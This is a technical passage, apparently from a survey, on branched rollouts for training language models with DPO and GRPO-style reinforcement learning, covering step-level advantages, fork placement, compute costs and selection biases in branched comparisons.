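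Actual speedups are smaller for short texts, which don't keep the hardware fully busy. On a summarization dataset, the prompts were typically 11 times as long as the responses, but training was only 1.12 times faster. Packing several examples into one sequence raised the speedup to 1.35 times over a baseline that also used packing.

The savings can be worthwhile when training takes a large part of the total compute. In Self-Explore, DPO took about half of the GPU time, so a long shared prefix could in principle have saved more time than the search for pits took. But the change speeds up only the training step, not the rollouts that find the branch points.

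## Branching during reinforcement learning

DPO on branched pairs first builds a dataset, then trains on it. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, trains on them, and generates new ones with its updated parameters. Branching fits this cycle well because the rollouts that score a step can also serve as training data. Each round also measures the step values with a recent version of the policy, so they stay up to date.

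### From pairs to groups

A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples $K$ responses to a prompt and compares each result $R_i$ with the group's mean:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_j$$

Most versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Training then changes the log-probability of every token in response $i$ in proportion to $A_i$. Before that division, one right and one wrong response get +0.5 and −0.5, which amounts to a preference pair. With eight responses and one success, the success gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If every response gets the same result, every $A_i$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

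Like a whole-response pair, GRPO treats every step of a response alike. Sampling the group from a shared prefix limits the comparison to what follows. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, calculate how much noise this removes. They compare each sibling with the average of the others, which gives an unbiased estimate of the advantage of the step at the branch. Its variance is

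$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid p)\big]\quad\text{instead of}\quad\frac{K}{K-1}\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

where $p$ is the prefix. The saving is the part of the variance that comes from differences between prefixes. In the example with openings G and H, that part was 19%, so branching after the opening would cut the variance by 19%.

He and colleagues also prove that the variance keeps falling as the branch point moves later. But this is partly because less remains to be decided, and siblings that branch just before the final answer nearly always agree.

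He and colleagues' method also passes each sibling's advantage back to the steps before the branch, with a discount. This can't teach the policy which prefixes are good. For any given prefix, the siblings' advantages average zero, a fact they use in their proof, so the earlier steps receive noise however good or bad they were.

### VinePPO and TreeRL

Two earlier methods estimate step values inside the training loop. Before GRPO, the standard algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value of every prefix. VinePPO (2024) replaces the critic with extra rollouts, which it uses only to measure values. As He and colleagues describe it, the method runs several completions from intermediate states, averages their results, and puts the averages into PPO's usual advantage formula. For the baker's failed solution, this would put most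 of the blame on the third line.

TreeRL (2025) trains on the branches too. It samples some responses, forks them at tokens the policy had given a low probability, and treats the result as one rollout tree. According to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which builds on the method, TreeRL gives each segment an advantage with two parts, one comparing it with the whole tree and the other comparing it with its siblings.

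### A tree with six endings

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, use nearly the same formula to train models that run Python code in the middle of their reasoning. Let $L(s)$ be the set of endings below segment $s$. The value and advantage of the segment are

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{|L(s)|}\sum_{\ell\in L(s)}R_\ell$$

$$A(s)=\underbrace{V(s)-V(\text{root})}_{\text{global}}+\underbrace{V(s)-V(\text{parent})}_{\text{local}}$$

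Suppose the baker's solution branches after step 2 into three different third lines, each with two endings. Three of the six endings are correct, so the root has a value of 0.5.

| Segment | Results below it | Value | Global | Local | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 ÷ 4 = 8 bags | 1, 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 8 × 3 = 24 (both endings) | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
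| 32 ÷ 4 = 9 bags | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 × 3 = 27 (both endings) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 dollars a roll | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 × 0.75 = 24 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 32 × 0.75 = 22.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The local part estimates the step's advantage in the original sense. It is zero for "9 × 3 = 27", a correct multiplication after the damage was done. The global part still pushes that line down, because it repeats a flaw of training on whole responses. If we ignore the tree and score the six endings as an ordinary group, the numbers for the endings below a segment add up to

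$$\sum_{\ell\in L(s)}\big(R_\ell-V(\text{root})\big)=|L(s)|\,\big(V(s)-V(\text{root})\big)$$

which is the global part times the number of endings. What the tree formula adds is the local part.

Li and colleagues tested this addition by training on the same kind of tree with ordinary group scores. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 70.6% with the ordinary scores and 73.5% with the tree formula. On AIME 2025 the figures were 61.7% and 65.6%, and on the science test GPQA-Diamond they were 64.3% and 66.7%. The ordinary scores were also divided by the standard deviation, so the local part may not account for the whole difference.

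A segment near the root appears in many complete responses, so training on all of them multiplies its weight. TreeRL reduces this effect by dividing each segment's advantage by $\sqrt{|L(s)|}$, where $L(s)$ is the set of complete responses that contain segment $s$. A segment in four responses then has twice the weight of a segment in one, instead of four times the weight.

Other methods average the children differently. *AT²PO* (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) weights each child by its entropy, a measure of how unsure the policy was when it wrote that turn. If a successful child has an entropy of 0.2 and a failed one 0.6, the parent's value is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for an unweighted average. The weighted value may help learning, but it no longer estimates the policy's chance of success.

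In *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) weight each child by its probability when computing the parent's value. The policy already samples likely children more often, so this counts probability twice. Long turns make the weights extremely unequal. For example, log-probabilities of −50 and −60 give weights of about 22,000 to 1, so the parent takes almost all its value from one child.

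### BranPO and its resemblance to DPO

BranPO, Zhao and colleagues' method for search agents, branches near the end of a response. It samples complete responses, cuts each one before its last step, and generates up to two new continuations from that point. If none changes the outcome, it may move the cut back a step and try again, up to three steps from the end on the hardest questions. It keeps a new continuation only if that continuation succeeds where the original failed, or the reverse.

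Each continuation then gets an advantage relative to the other continuations for the same question. The prefix gets a separate advantage, which compares the average result of its continuations with the averages of other prefixes. Siblings share a prefix, so comparing them can't provide this. However, stopping the search at the first opposite result distorts the average. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, any prefix with one original and one opposite continuation averages 0.5, whether the policy succeeds from there 10% or 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this filter introduces bias.

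They also show how the update on a good and a bad continuation resembles DPO. Let $C^+$ and $C^-$ be the two continuations of prefix $p$, and write

$$\Delta=\log\pi_\theta(C^+\mid p)-\log\pi_\theta(C^-\mid p)$$

If their advantages are $+c$ and $-c$, the policy-gradient update moves the parameters in the direction $c\,\nabla\Delta$. A DPO update on the same pair moves them in the direction

$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\nabla\Delta,\qquad z=\beta(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

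where $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap under the reference model. At the start of training $z$ is 0, so the DPO update is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla\Delta$. The two updates differ only in size. Very similar continuations can presumably cause the same likelihood displacement here as in DPO.

The match is only local because DPO reduces the pair's weight as the gap grows, to about $0.12\beta$ when $z$ is 2. The policy-gradient weight stays at $c$ until the next round of sampling produces fewer failures.

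It also requires equal and opposite advantages, but BranPO calculates each advantage by subtracting the average reward over all of a question's continuations. If 80% of those succeed, a success gets +0.2 and a failure −0.8 before scaling, so the update mostly lowers the failure's probability.

### Restoring the environment

Restoring a prefix takes care even when it is only text. Zhao and colleagues found that converting the tokens of earlier turns to text and back could produce different tokens, so they store the original ones.

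An agent that uses tools also changes things outside its text. It may have edited files, started programs or put items in a shopping basket. If a new sibling starts with the files as the first attempt left them, the two no longer share a starting state. He and colleagues therefore take a snapshot of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works, and restore it for each sibling. The snapshot can be a copy of the file system or a whole virtual machine, or an exported browser session. Their theorems assume that whatever happens next has the same probabilities in the restored environment as in the original.

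For a search agent, the documents retrieved so far are part of the prefix and must be in every sibling's context. Training skips those tokens because the policy didn't write them. Later search results can still differ between siblings for reasons unrelated to the agent's decision. A fixed document collection returns the same pages for the same query, but a live web page may change or fail to load between one sibling and the next.

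Simulators have hidden state as well. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which branches in physics simulations and Atari games, saves the state of the random-number generator, the number of elapsed steps and the running averages used to scale rewards. Restoring the generator's state gives siblings the same stream of random events, as in the vine procedure of 2015, while the policy still samples new actions.

The number of elapsed steps matters because siblings need the same remaining step budget. If an agent may take 50 steps and the branch comes after step 40, each sibling should have ten left. If the counter restarts at zero, the new sibling gets 50 and could win just because it had more steps. The context window also limits how long a sibling can continue. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for software-engineering agents, branches only where the prefix leaves enough room for a continuation.

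*SPROUT* also uses a reviewer's diagnosis of what went wrong to guide the first turn of the new branch. The policy then trains on the branch without seeing the diagnosis. The paper notes that this isn't on-policy training, since the agent might never have written that turn without help. The same is true of Li and colleagues' method, which inserts a hint that makes the model write code. Such branches can teach behavior that ordinary sampling rarely produces, but the comparison then includes the effect of the help.

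### What a branch costs

A branch from a random point has, on average, half a response left to generate. If a method samples $M$ first responses and $N$ branches from each, the expected cost in full responses is

$$M\Big(1+\frac{N}{2}\Big)$$

and the tree has $M(N+1)$ scored endings. Four first responses with two branches each cost as much as eight full responses but yield 12 results. Zong and colleagues use the same rule in another form. They start with $M$ responses and then, in each of $L$ rounds, branch from the $K$ most uncertain turns, at a cost of $M+LK/2$ full responses.

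The factor of one half depends on where the branches start. If the average branch point is a fraction $f$ of the way through the response, the total amount of generation becomes $M(1+N(1-f))$. Branches that start near the end require few new tokens, and those that start near the beginning require almost as many as a new response.

The rule also counts only generation. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* trains on all 12 endings as separate sequences, prefixes included, so sharing a prefix doesn't reduce computation in the training step. BranPO was slower than GRPO at generating responses but faster at updating the policy. In the first five training steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, generation took 191 seconds per step, compared with 108 for GRPO, and policy updates took 182 seconds, compared with 251. The total time per step was 429 seconds for BranPO and 439 for GRPO.

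"Equal budget" can therefore mean several things. He and colleagues give their branched method and GRPO the same number of scored results. The branched method probably generates less text, since branches are shorter than full responses, but it also has to save and restore sandboxes. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) fixes the number of rollouts per problem and uses any leftover branches for new, independent responses.

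### Where to fork

A fork is wasted if its siblings all get the same result, which happens 98% of the time with two siblings and a step value of 0.99. It is best to fork where the outcome is still open and the next step affects it. Finding these places with rollouts would use up the budget, so researchers look for signs that take less compute to find.

The most common one is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{t}\pi(t\mid p)\log\pi(t\mid p)$$

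Entropy is high when the policy assigns similar probabilities to many possible next tokens. He et al. measure it where the agent is about to begin a new action, and keep their branch points at least 64 tokens apart. Zong et al. average the uncertainty over a whole turn and subtract a penalty for places that already have many branches. But entropy also rises when the policy is uncertain only about wording, such as whether to write "So" or "Next".

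*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* instead looks for changes in the model's likely final answer. Its main version cuts off a finished response at each of up to 16 line breaks, adds words such as "So the final answer is", and records the probabilities for the next token. It then forks just before the segment that changed those probabilities most. In the baker's problem, the likely answer might be 24 after step 2 and 27 after the slip, so the fork would go before step 3. These checks take about 1% of the computation in a mathematics training step. A second version looks for the same kind of shift in the model's internal activations.

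The first version reads only one token, so it can miss a change in a number. Some models split numbers into single digits, so in the baker's problem, 24 and 27 would both start with the token 2. When the researchers read four tokens instead of one, average accuracy in one of their mathematics experiments rose from 23.3% to 26.8%.

Three sets of results compare a placement rule with random forks:

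| Source | Rule | Measure | Random | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeRL | Improbable token | Pass rate when sampling | – | 2.1 points higher |
| Li and colleagues | Entropy | AIME 2024 after training | 66.8 | 73.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Entropy | AIME 2025 after training | 60.3 | 65.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Entropy | GPQA-Diamond after training | 61.2 | 66.7 |
| *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* | Entropy | Error on AIME (lower is better) | 4.17 | 4.10 |
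| *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* | Expected answer | Error on AIME (lower is better) | 4.17 | 4.07 |

The TreeRL figure comes from *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, which gives no margin of error. The paper also reports that TreeRL's rule used about 8% fewer tokens than forking at random.

Li and colleagues' experiment has the largest differences, at 5.3 to 6.7 points. They give no error bars, but the AIME scores are consistent with 24 attempts at each of 30 problems. If so, random variation in the test attempts gives a difference between two such scores a standard error of at most 2.5 points. Variation between training runs would add to that, and measuring it would require repeated runs. Their method also inserts a hint to write code at each fork, and the entropy rule selects forks only from places where a clause has just ended. If the random forks could fall mid-sentence,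 some of the gain may come from putting the hint where it reads naturally.

The last two rows show a different measure, which is how badly straight lines between ten chosen points fit the whole curve of step values. Before any training, the researchers estimated the step value at up to 128 line breaks in a response, with 16 completions at each, and every rule picked ten of these points. The best possible choice had an average error of 2.87. The entropy and expected-answer rules were both close to random. Entropy closed 5% of the gap between random and best, and the expected answer closed 7%. On GPQA-Diamond the figures were 6% and 9%.

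Noise in the value curve makes such tests hard to interpret. In the solution the paper uses as its main example, the ten forks chosen by expected answer covered a total change in value of 1.56, compared with 0.44 for those chosen by entropy. Six of the entropy forks were clearly wasted, because they fell where all 16 completions succeeded. But the forks chosen by expected answer fell where the value was around 0.8. With 16 completions per point, noise alone would produce a total change of about 1.1 across ten comparisons there.

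The training experiments had no random forks, and used the middle of the response as the simple baseline. Each cell gives average accuracy in mathematics, followed by programming:

| Fork rule | OLMo-3-7B | Nemotron-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 19.5 / 31.0 | 40.9 / 64.5 | 28.6 / 31.8 |
| Entropy | 20.7 / 29.0 | 40.0 / 62.9 | 28.7 / 31.7 |
| Expected answer | 23.3 / 34.9 | 45.1 / 64.0 | 28.7 / 32.2 |
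| Internal activations | 22.2 / 31.5 | 45.1 / 62.8 | 29.6 / 31.4 |

Forking by entropy beat forking at the midpoint in only two of six comparisons, both by small margins. Forking by expected answer beat the midpoint in five, by 0.1 to 4.2 points. The paper does not report the spread across repeated runs, but the larger margins persisted when the researchers changed the rule for choosing which checkpoint to report.

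The gains for Qwen3-4B may have been small because its forks increasingly led to the same answer. After training, 63% of the siblings forked from its solutions reached the same answer as the original, compared with 5% before. This check covered only six problems, but it suggests that forks, wherever they are placed, become less informative as a policy becomes more predictable.

### Branched and unbranched training at equal cost

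Zou and colleagues varied the shape of the tree while holding the expected cost fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching. The scores are averages over four tests of questions that combine several facts, and over four tests of longer web research:

| First responses | Branches from each | Cost | Multi-fact questions | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 43.7 | 11.3 |
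| 4 | 2 | 8 | 44.1 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 44.1 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 43.0 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 43.3 | 11.3 |

Branching added 0.5 points on the shorter tasks and 4.2 on the longer ones. All five rows also use a new loss, which sets a target for how far each turn's probability should move and stops the update there. With an ordinary policy-gradient update, the same kind of tree beat GRPO by 0.03 points on the shorter tasks and 0.9 on web research. The new loss without branches scored 0.9 points below GRPO on web research. Neither change did much on its own, so the large gain depends on combining them, or is partly luck. Some of the tests are small. On GAIA, the full method answered three more questions correctly than GRPO.

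In their agent experiments, He and colleagues report gains of 3.6 to 6.1 points over unbranched methods. The tasks were shopping on a simulated website, household chores described in text, and repairing software.

Tree methods can also do worse than ordinary GRPO. Zhao and colleagues retrained three of them on a set of harder search questions. The scores measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, averaged over four tests:

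| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no branches | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Tree-GRPO | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| ARPO | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| AEPO | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| BranPO | 55.6 | 59.8 |

Tree-GRPO, ARPO and AEPO scored lower than GRPO in five of six comparisons, by as much as 5.1 points. ARPO and AEPO, which use entropy to decide where to branch, had 16 responses per question, while GRPO had only eight. The developers of a new method may not tune competing methods as carefully as their own. But Zong and colleagues also had trouble with Tree-GRPO. When they used it with Qwen3 models, training sometimes collapsed early.

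BranPO's lead of 2.6 to 2.8 points calls for some caution. Zhao and colleagues prove that BranPO reduces to GRPO when it has no branches, yet in a smaller experiment the version without branches scored 48.5 and GRPO scored 50.7. Chance or some other part of the method must explain this 2.2-point gap, which is nearly as large as the lead.

Li and colleagues' results are mixed too. With Qwen3-4B, they compared branching with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that they trained without branches or tools. Random forks did worse than DAPO on all three tests, while entropy forks did better on all three. With the larger Qwen3-8B, an unbranched method that rewards early use of code scored 61.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 57.6% for the tree method.

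Steps can also be credited separately without branching. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with up to 50 steps, GRPO completed 77.6% of tasks and BranPO completed 93.6%. GiGPO, which scores individual steps without generating branches, completed 90.8%, so most of the improvement over GRPO did not require branching.

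## How selection biases branched comparisons

A shared prefix removes differences that arose before the branch, but it can't remove those that come from choosing which branch points, siblings and pairs to keep. Nearly every method makes such choices because most branch points yield no useful pair, and many of the choices depend on how the responses turned out. More data averages out the random errors that result, but not the errors that consistently push the policy in one direction.

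### Which prefixes enter

Step-DPO and Self-Explore branch only from failed responses. Setlur and colleagues do the same in the basic version of their method, although their theorem assumes that the prefixes come from the policy's ordinary sampling.

Take the openings G and H from earlier. The policy starts with each half the time, and succeeds 72% of the time from G and 28% from H. H therefore accounts for 72% of the failures. If $\bar V$ is the overall success rate, the share of prefix $p$ among failed responses is

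$$P(p\mid\text{failure})=P(p)\,\frac{1-V(p)}{1-\bar V}$$

Selecting prefixes because an old continuation failed doesn't distort the comparison at any one prefix, provided both continuations being compared are new. Once the prefix is fixed, the old continuation's failure doesn't affect the new ones. A policy that could learn a separate rule for every prefix would also reach the same optimum regardless of the mix of prefixes.

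A real network uses the same parameters for every prefix, so what it learns depends on the mix of prefixes in its training data. Suppose that starting the solution over raises the chance of success by 10 points after H but lowers it by 15 points after G, and that the policy has trouble telling the two situations apart. Starting over then lowers the chance of success by an average of 2.5 points across the openings the policy actually uses, but raises it by an average of 3 points across the prefixes of failed responses. Training on the failures alone would therefore teach the policy to start over too often.

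The mix of prefixes also goes out of date as the policy changes. If the policy learns to begin with G 80% of the time, H makes up 20% of its openings and 39% of its failures, but still supplies 72% of the prefixes in the old dataset.

Filtering by difficulty also biases the comparisons. Pivotal Token Search keeps only questions with a success rate between 20% and 80%. If success is measured only once, a question that the policy solves 15% of the time stays out even if training would raise that to 40%, and a question that has risen from 70% to 90% stays in. Measuring success again after each round fixes this but requires new rollouts for every candidate question.

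It is also unclear how much the filter helps. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested one in ordinary reinforcement learning without branches. Keeping the questions with a predicted success rate closest to 50% increased the share of groups with both successes and failures by 8 to 19 percentage points. Accuracy rose significantly in four of the five settings where the candidate questions were hard on average, but in none of the seven where they were easier. For one small model, aiming for 85% worked as well as aiming for 50%, without producing more mixed groups. The benefit may therefore have come from making a hard training set easier.

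A developer can also keep the filtered prefixes and weight each one by $(1-\bar V)/(1-V(p))$ to undo the restriction to failures. Prefixes with opening G then count 1.79 times and those with H 0.69 times, which restores the even split. This requires an estimate of $V(p)$, and it can't bring back prefixes from which the policy never fails.

Correcting for a change in the policy is harder. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, show that the exact weight is a product over all tokens up to the current one:

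$$\rho_{1:t}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

The weight is about 145 if the new policy makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, and about 0.007 if it makes each one 1% less likely, so a few prefixes would dominate training. Most methods use only the current token's ratio and leave the prefix uncorrected. Lei and colleagues multiply that ratio by the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens, which is biased but can't explode. In their experiments with old responses, this made training more stable and gave higher peak accuracy than four other methods. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same exact weight and proposes a different approximation with lower variance.

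Unrepresentative prefixes are sometimes useful. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies problems that a model almost never solved in 512 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal from such problems. The paper's method, PrefixRL, samples until the model finds one correct solution to each problem, cuts that solution partway through, and trains the model to finish it. It masks the prefix in the loss and also trains on the original problems.

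The best policy for this mixture is provably also the best policy for the original problems alone, provided the prefixes come from correct solutions that some optimal policy in the model class would write. That policy solves both the original problems and the prefixed ones, so the two goals don't conflict. Starting over after G and H was different because no single rule was best in both situations.

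PrefixRL used half as much computation as supervised training followed by reinforcement learning to reach the same training reward, including the computation used to find the solutions. Training only on prefixed problems also improved performance on the original problems. But the theorem applies only to the final optimum. With limited training or a limited model, the choice of prefixes still affects what the policy learns.

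### Which pairs survive

If two siblings both succeed or both fail, a program that checks answers scores them equally, and most methods drop these ties. With one rollout per step, a model trained on the remaining pairs learns a difference in the log odds of success, as derived earlier. Epidemiologists get an odds ratio from matched pairs of patients for the same reason, since only the pairs with different outcomes carry information.

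Log odds stretch small differences near 0% and 100%. In the table below, the policy starts by choosing each of two steps half the time, and DPO training with $\beta=0.5$ reaches its ideal optimum:

| Success rates of the two steps | Pairs that survive | Better step on the chosen side | Overall success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 3% | 67% | 1.5% → 1.8% |
| 67% and 50% | 50% | 67% | 58.5% → 63.7% |
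| 99% and 98% | 3% | 67% | 98.5% → 98.8% |

The surviving pairs look the same in all three cases, so the policy moves equally far toward the better step, choosing it about 80% of the time, even though the gain in the middle row is 17 times as large as in the others. The filter never reverses which step is better, but it removes information about how much the choice matters.

The number of pairs also matters for a network that has to compromise between prefixes. With the same number of attempts, the middle comparison produces 17 times as many pairs, which roughly offsets the problem. The offset disappears if the developer keeps sampling at each branch point until a mixed pair appears.

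The effect is easy to calculate for policy-gradient updates. Let $p$ be the chance of success from a branch point. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use the fact that the average gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ over correct responses is $\nabla\log p$. Over incorrect responses it is $\nabla\log(1-p)$, so a pair with one of each gives, on average,

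$$\nabla\log p-\nabla\log(1-p)=\nabla\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Training on one mixed pair from every branch point therefore pushes the policy to maximize average log odds. If the developer instead samples two siblings once and counts a tie as a zero update, the gradient is multiplied by the chance of a mixed pair, $2p(1-p)$, and becomes $2\nabla p$. This is the ordinary goal of raising the success rate, so dropping ties is harmless in this case, but replacing them with mixed pairs changes the objective.

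Davis and Recht show that common weighting rules also correspond to different objectives. From their formulas, we can calculate how much a one-point improvement counts at different success rates, relative to the same improvement at 50%:

| Rule | Quantity maximized | At 1% | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each success equally | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by the standard deviation, as in GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 5 | 1 | 5 |
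| Average over correct responses only | $\log p$ | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Divide by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 25 | 1 | 25 |

These figures assume large groups. All four quantities are highest when every answer is correct, so the choice among them wouldn't matter for a policy that could reach that point. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of them to plain $p$.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the same filter in groups larger than two. Since GRPO learns only from mixed groups, the paper calculates the average error of the advantage estimate in those groups. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, mixed groups of eight have an average success rate of 15%. An incorrect response in such a group gets an average advantage of −0.145, although its true advantage is −0.05. On easy questions, the estimated advantage is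 too high on average.

Their theorem applies only to the groups that remain. As they note, the group average is unbiased if we count all groups, and the missing ones would have contributed zero to the update. Yang and colleagues adjust the advantages according to each question's difficulty and the model's recent success rate, which improved GRPO and related methods on five mathematics tests. The improvement supports giving hard questions more weight, but it doesn't show that ordinary GRPO moves in a biased direction.

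Another option is to keep the ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) develops versions of DPO in which a tie is a possible label. When the 2% and 1% steps in the table above are compared, 97% of attempts end in a tie, and training on those ties would teach the model that the two steps are close. The drawback is that the model has to process many pairs that carry little information.

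### Picking the best and worst

Suppose eight siblings all have a true value of 50%, and we score each one with eight rollouts. Each estimate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. On average, the highest-scoring sibling gets about 75% and the lowest-scoring about 25%, so they appear to differ by 50 points even though their true values are equal.

When $N$ options are equally good and their estimates have normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate is too high by $\sigma m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives this formula for the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize. For eight siblings, $m_N$ is 1.42. The apparent gap between the best and worst of several identical siblings is twice the overestimate:

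| Siblings | 8 rollouts each | 32 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 4 | 36 points | 18 points |
| 8 | 50 points | 25 points |
| 16 | 62 points | 31 points |

More siblings make the problem worse. But real siblings differ in true value, so the winner is usually somewhat better than average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) estimates how much of the winner's apparent lead is real from the share of the score variance that reflects true differences. If the true values of eight siblings have a standard deviation of 10 points, that share is 24% with eight rollouts each. On average, the best-scoring sibling then scores about 79% but has a true value of about 57%. With 32 rollouts each, it scores about 69% and has a true value of about 61%.

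Whether the exaggeration affects training depends on how the method uses the scores. Plain DPO uses only their order. If the siblings are equally good, each is as likely to be ranked first as last, and the updates cancel over many pairs. The rule of Xie and colleagues, which pairs the highest-valued step with the lowest, therefore mainly adds noise to the labels. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a related point about randomized experiments, where someone who only wants the best treatment needs to choose the right one, even if the estimate of its effect is too high.

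Exaggerated scores do more damage when the method uses their size, as *CPL* does in its margin, because a 50-point difference that arose by chance can then cause a large change in the policy. Thresholds don't reliably filter out these differences. A rule that accepts a group when its best and worst siblings differ by at least 30 points would accept about 90% of groups of eight identical siblings, whose scores differ only by chance. In a search tree, carrying the highest child value up to the parent repeats the overestimate at every level. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces this problem to 1993 work on reinforcement learning by Thrun and Schwartz, and analyzes it in language models that keep only the highest-scoring partial solutions.

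Measuring some siblings more precisely than others causes another error. In an auction with ten bidders, a bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, if ten siblings were equally good and we measured one exactly and the rest roughly, the exactly measured one would almost never score best or worst, so it would rarely enter a pair.

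Comparing new siblings with a fixed incumbent makes the error one-sided. Suppose a new step is truly 10 points worse than the incumbent, and the measured difference has a standard error of 10 points. The new step will appear better 16% of the time, by an average of 5 points when it does. If the method keeps only apparent improvements, every pair it keeps in this case will label the worse step as preferred.

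Recent methods still choose and score with the same rollouts. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) samples several continuations after each candidate reply in a conversation and requires at least one to reach a score of 7. It then keeps the reply with the highest average score and has a model extract a social strategy from it, so some strategies may come from replies that scored well by luck. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), which rewards a model for proposing at least one good approach to a problem, accepts the upward bias from taking the maximum because the averages carry more information than a single success or failure.

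The standard remedy is double estimation, which *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes. It splits the samples at random, finds the option with the highest average in one half, and reports that option's average in the other half, so the luck that made the option win doesn't affect its reported score.

With the eight unequal siblings above and four rollouts for choosing, splitting lowers the winner's average true value from 57% to 55%. The reported value is correct for the winner, but lower than the value of the truly best sibling, which averages 64%. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) shows that this kind of estimate underestimates the maximum on average, and that reducing its variance can introduce a large bias.

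A branched method can avoid most of this disadvantage by using all 64 rollouts to choose the best and worst siblings, then running eight new rollouts for each, which adds 25% more rollouts. If the siblings are equally good, the new estimates differ by zero on average, so a margin based on them is unbiased.

### Siblings with different histories

Many methods compare an existing continuation, the incumbent, with a fresh sibling that follows the same prefix. Unlike the sibling, the incumbent has already passed through the rule that picked the branch point.

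The simplest case is an incumbent taken from a failed response. Suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time from some prefix, whatever step it takes next. The incumbent has a result of 0 because we chose it for failing, while fresh siblings average 0.5. Someone comparing these results would conclude that the fresh siblings had better steps, although the choice of step makes no difference.

A preference pair can survive this kind of selection. Say that the rejected step always comes from a failed incumbent and the chosen step from a successful fresh sibling, as in Step-DPO. Let $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the rules that generate the chosen and rejected sides, and let $v_a$ and $v_b$ be the values of steps $a$ and $b$. The odds that $a$ is the chosen step when the pair contains both are

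$$\frac{v_a/(1-v_a)}{v_b/(1-v_b)}\times\frac{q_w(a)/q_w(b)}{q_l(a)/q_l(b)}$$

If the same policy generates both sides under the same settings, the second fraction is 1, so training on the pair teaches the model the same log odds as training on two fresh siblings would. A step that makes no difference appears equally often on each side.

If the chosen and rejected sides are sampled with different settings, the policy also learns that difference. Step-Controlled DPO samples its rejected side at a higher temperature. Suppose the policy gives two equally good steps probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, which was used to sample the original, chosen solution. At a temperature of 1.4, the probabilities become 83% and 17%. The more likely step is then on the chosen side in 65% of the pairs that contain both, so training makes the policy less varied without making it more accurate. Peng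 and colleagues suppress words such as "wait" only on the chosen side, which teaches the policy to avoid them even when they do no harm. Their method is partly intended to do this, but the learned avoidance isn't evidence that the words caused failures.

*Davinci-Tool* (2026), on agents that use tools, handles some of this by restoring the same environment for every sibling and using the same greedy rule (always taking the most likely token) for all continuations. But it chooses the incumbent's decision greedily and samples the two fresh siblings' decisions at a temperature of 1. Suppose the most likely decision has a probability of 60% and succeeds 80% of the time, and the only other possible decision succeeds 50% of the time. The incumbents then average 80% and the fresh siblings 68%. The gap reflects a real difference between decisions, but it would be wrong to treat the two groups as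 samples from the same rule.

### SIPO

In *SIPO*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these histories in search agents trained by reinforcement learning. They started from AT²PO's trees, which branch at turns where the policy was uncertain. Their version ranks turns by surprisal, the negative log-probability of what the policy wrote, minus a small penalty for existing siblings. It then returns to the context before each high-ranking turn and samples a new turn.

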